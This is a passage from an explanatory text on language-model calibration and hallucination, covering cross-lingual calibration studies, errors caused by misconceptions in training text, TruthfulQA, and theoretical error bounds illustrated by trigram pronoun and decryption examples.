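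The questions may be harder for the models in these languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the difference in ranking almost disappeared. Most of the difference remained when he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, but accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. The study therefore can't separate the effect of weaker confidence from the effect of harder questions.

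Changed inputs do not always ruin calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a correction on some languages and tested it on others. The method's theoretical guarantee no longer applied to the new languages, but its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' token probabilities.

The safest way to find out is to label some of the new inputs. With 100 labeled cases, the sampling error in measured accuracy is typically at most five percentage points, small enough to reveal a drop like the one from 60% to 36%. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses even fewer. Developers often put solved examples in the prompt to show a model a new task. This usually raises accuracy, but the researchers found that it did not reliably improve calibration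 and sometimes made it worse. They trained a small separate model that checks how well the language model predicts the answers to these examples and then corrects its confidence on the next question. On eight new tasks, this reduced the average calibration error from 12.2 to 4.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 18.3 to 6.1 points for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with different ways of choosing the examples.

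### Misconceptions in the training text

The theorems about arbitrary facts assume error-free training text. Real text contains many errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further. A base model calibrated to text repeats a common misconception about as often as people write it. More data of the same kind would not help, because the misconception would be just as common there.

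The usual ways to reduce errors can make this kind worse. Suppose the training text contains two answers to a question, the truth and one misconception, and a model gives each as often as it appears there. The last column below shows the error rate under a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Share of text with the misconception | Sampled answer wrong | Top answer wrong | Wrong when two answers agree |
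|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 94% |

A low temperature or a consistency check suppresses errors that only a minority of writers make, but reinforces those of the majority. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* that agreement between samples does not show that an answer is right, since a model may consistently give a wrong one. Samples can also disagree without any of them being wrong, as when two recipes for lunch contradict each other but are both fine.

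A model that repeats misconceptions can still be calibrated on ordinary trivia, because few trivia questions involve them. The same model can be miscalibrated on a test made up of questions that do. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models match their training text more closely. However, they had removed some questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so these scores exaggerate how often models repeat misconceptions in ordinary use.

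Post-training can reduce these errors because it rewards something other than matching the training text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after post-training. Kalai and colleagues likewise conclude that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This works only when the people or systems judging the answers are more accurate than the training text.

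### Patterns that a model cannot represent

Some errors occur even when the training text is correct and contains every fact the model needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model that mixes up pronouns. Suppose half of the prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and the other half start with "He" instead. The only possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind", and the correct one is the one that matches the pronoun.

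A trigram model sees only the last two words, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability a after both prompts. Its error rate is

½(1 − a) + ½a = ½,

whatever a is. A model with a = ½ is perfectly calibrated, since each response has a probability of 50% and is right half the time. More training text cannot reduce the error. A model of this type would need to look back eight words to reach the pronoun, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10³² possible sequences of eight words.

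Kalai and colleagues derive the same limit from a theorem about multiple-choice questions. Suppose every prompt has exactly one right response and at least C − 1 wrong ones. As in their main theorem, the model has to classify responses as valid or invalid, but it may now accept those with a probability above any threshold t. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve with any threshold. Then every model of that type has an error rate of

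err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt.

We can prove this by choosing t at random between 0 and 1, so that the classifier accepts each response with exactly the probability the model gives it.

- Right responses make up half of the test. The classifier rejects them as often as the model fails to produce them, which adds err/2 to the misclassification rate.
- Wrong responses make up the other half. The test draws each one with probability at most 1/(C − 1), so accepting them adds at most err/(2(C − 1)).

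The average misclassification rate is therefore at most err × C/(2(C − 1)). Some threshold has a misclassification rate no higher than the average, so opt can't exceed this bound. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Each of the two prompts has two options, so C is 2. A trigram classifier must treat "her mind" the same way after "She" and "He", although it is correct only after "She". The classifier is therefore wrong half the time, so opt is ½ and the model's error rate is at least ½. With four options and the same opt, the bound is 75%, which is the error rate of random guessing. Unlike the theorem for arbitrary facts, this one does not include the calibration gap δ, so its bound also applies to miscalibrated models.

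A calibrated model can be expected to make errors on new inputs when prompts with different answers look the same to it, or when its input hides the relevant detail. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as four tokens instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so a better way of computing the answer fixed the error without more facts.

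For some questions, no practical computation is enough. Kalai and colleagues consider prompts that ask for the decryption of a message, with training text that always gives the right answer. If there are M possible messages, a model's error rate is at least

1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ,

where β measures how much better than a coin toss the model can tell right decryptions from wrong ones. With a million possible messages, a β of 1% and no calibration gap, the model is wrong at least 99% of the time. More examples would not help, because cryptographers design secure ciphers so that seeing many decrypted messages does not make the next one readable without the key.
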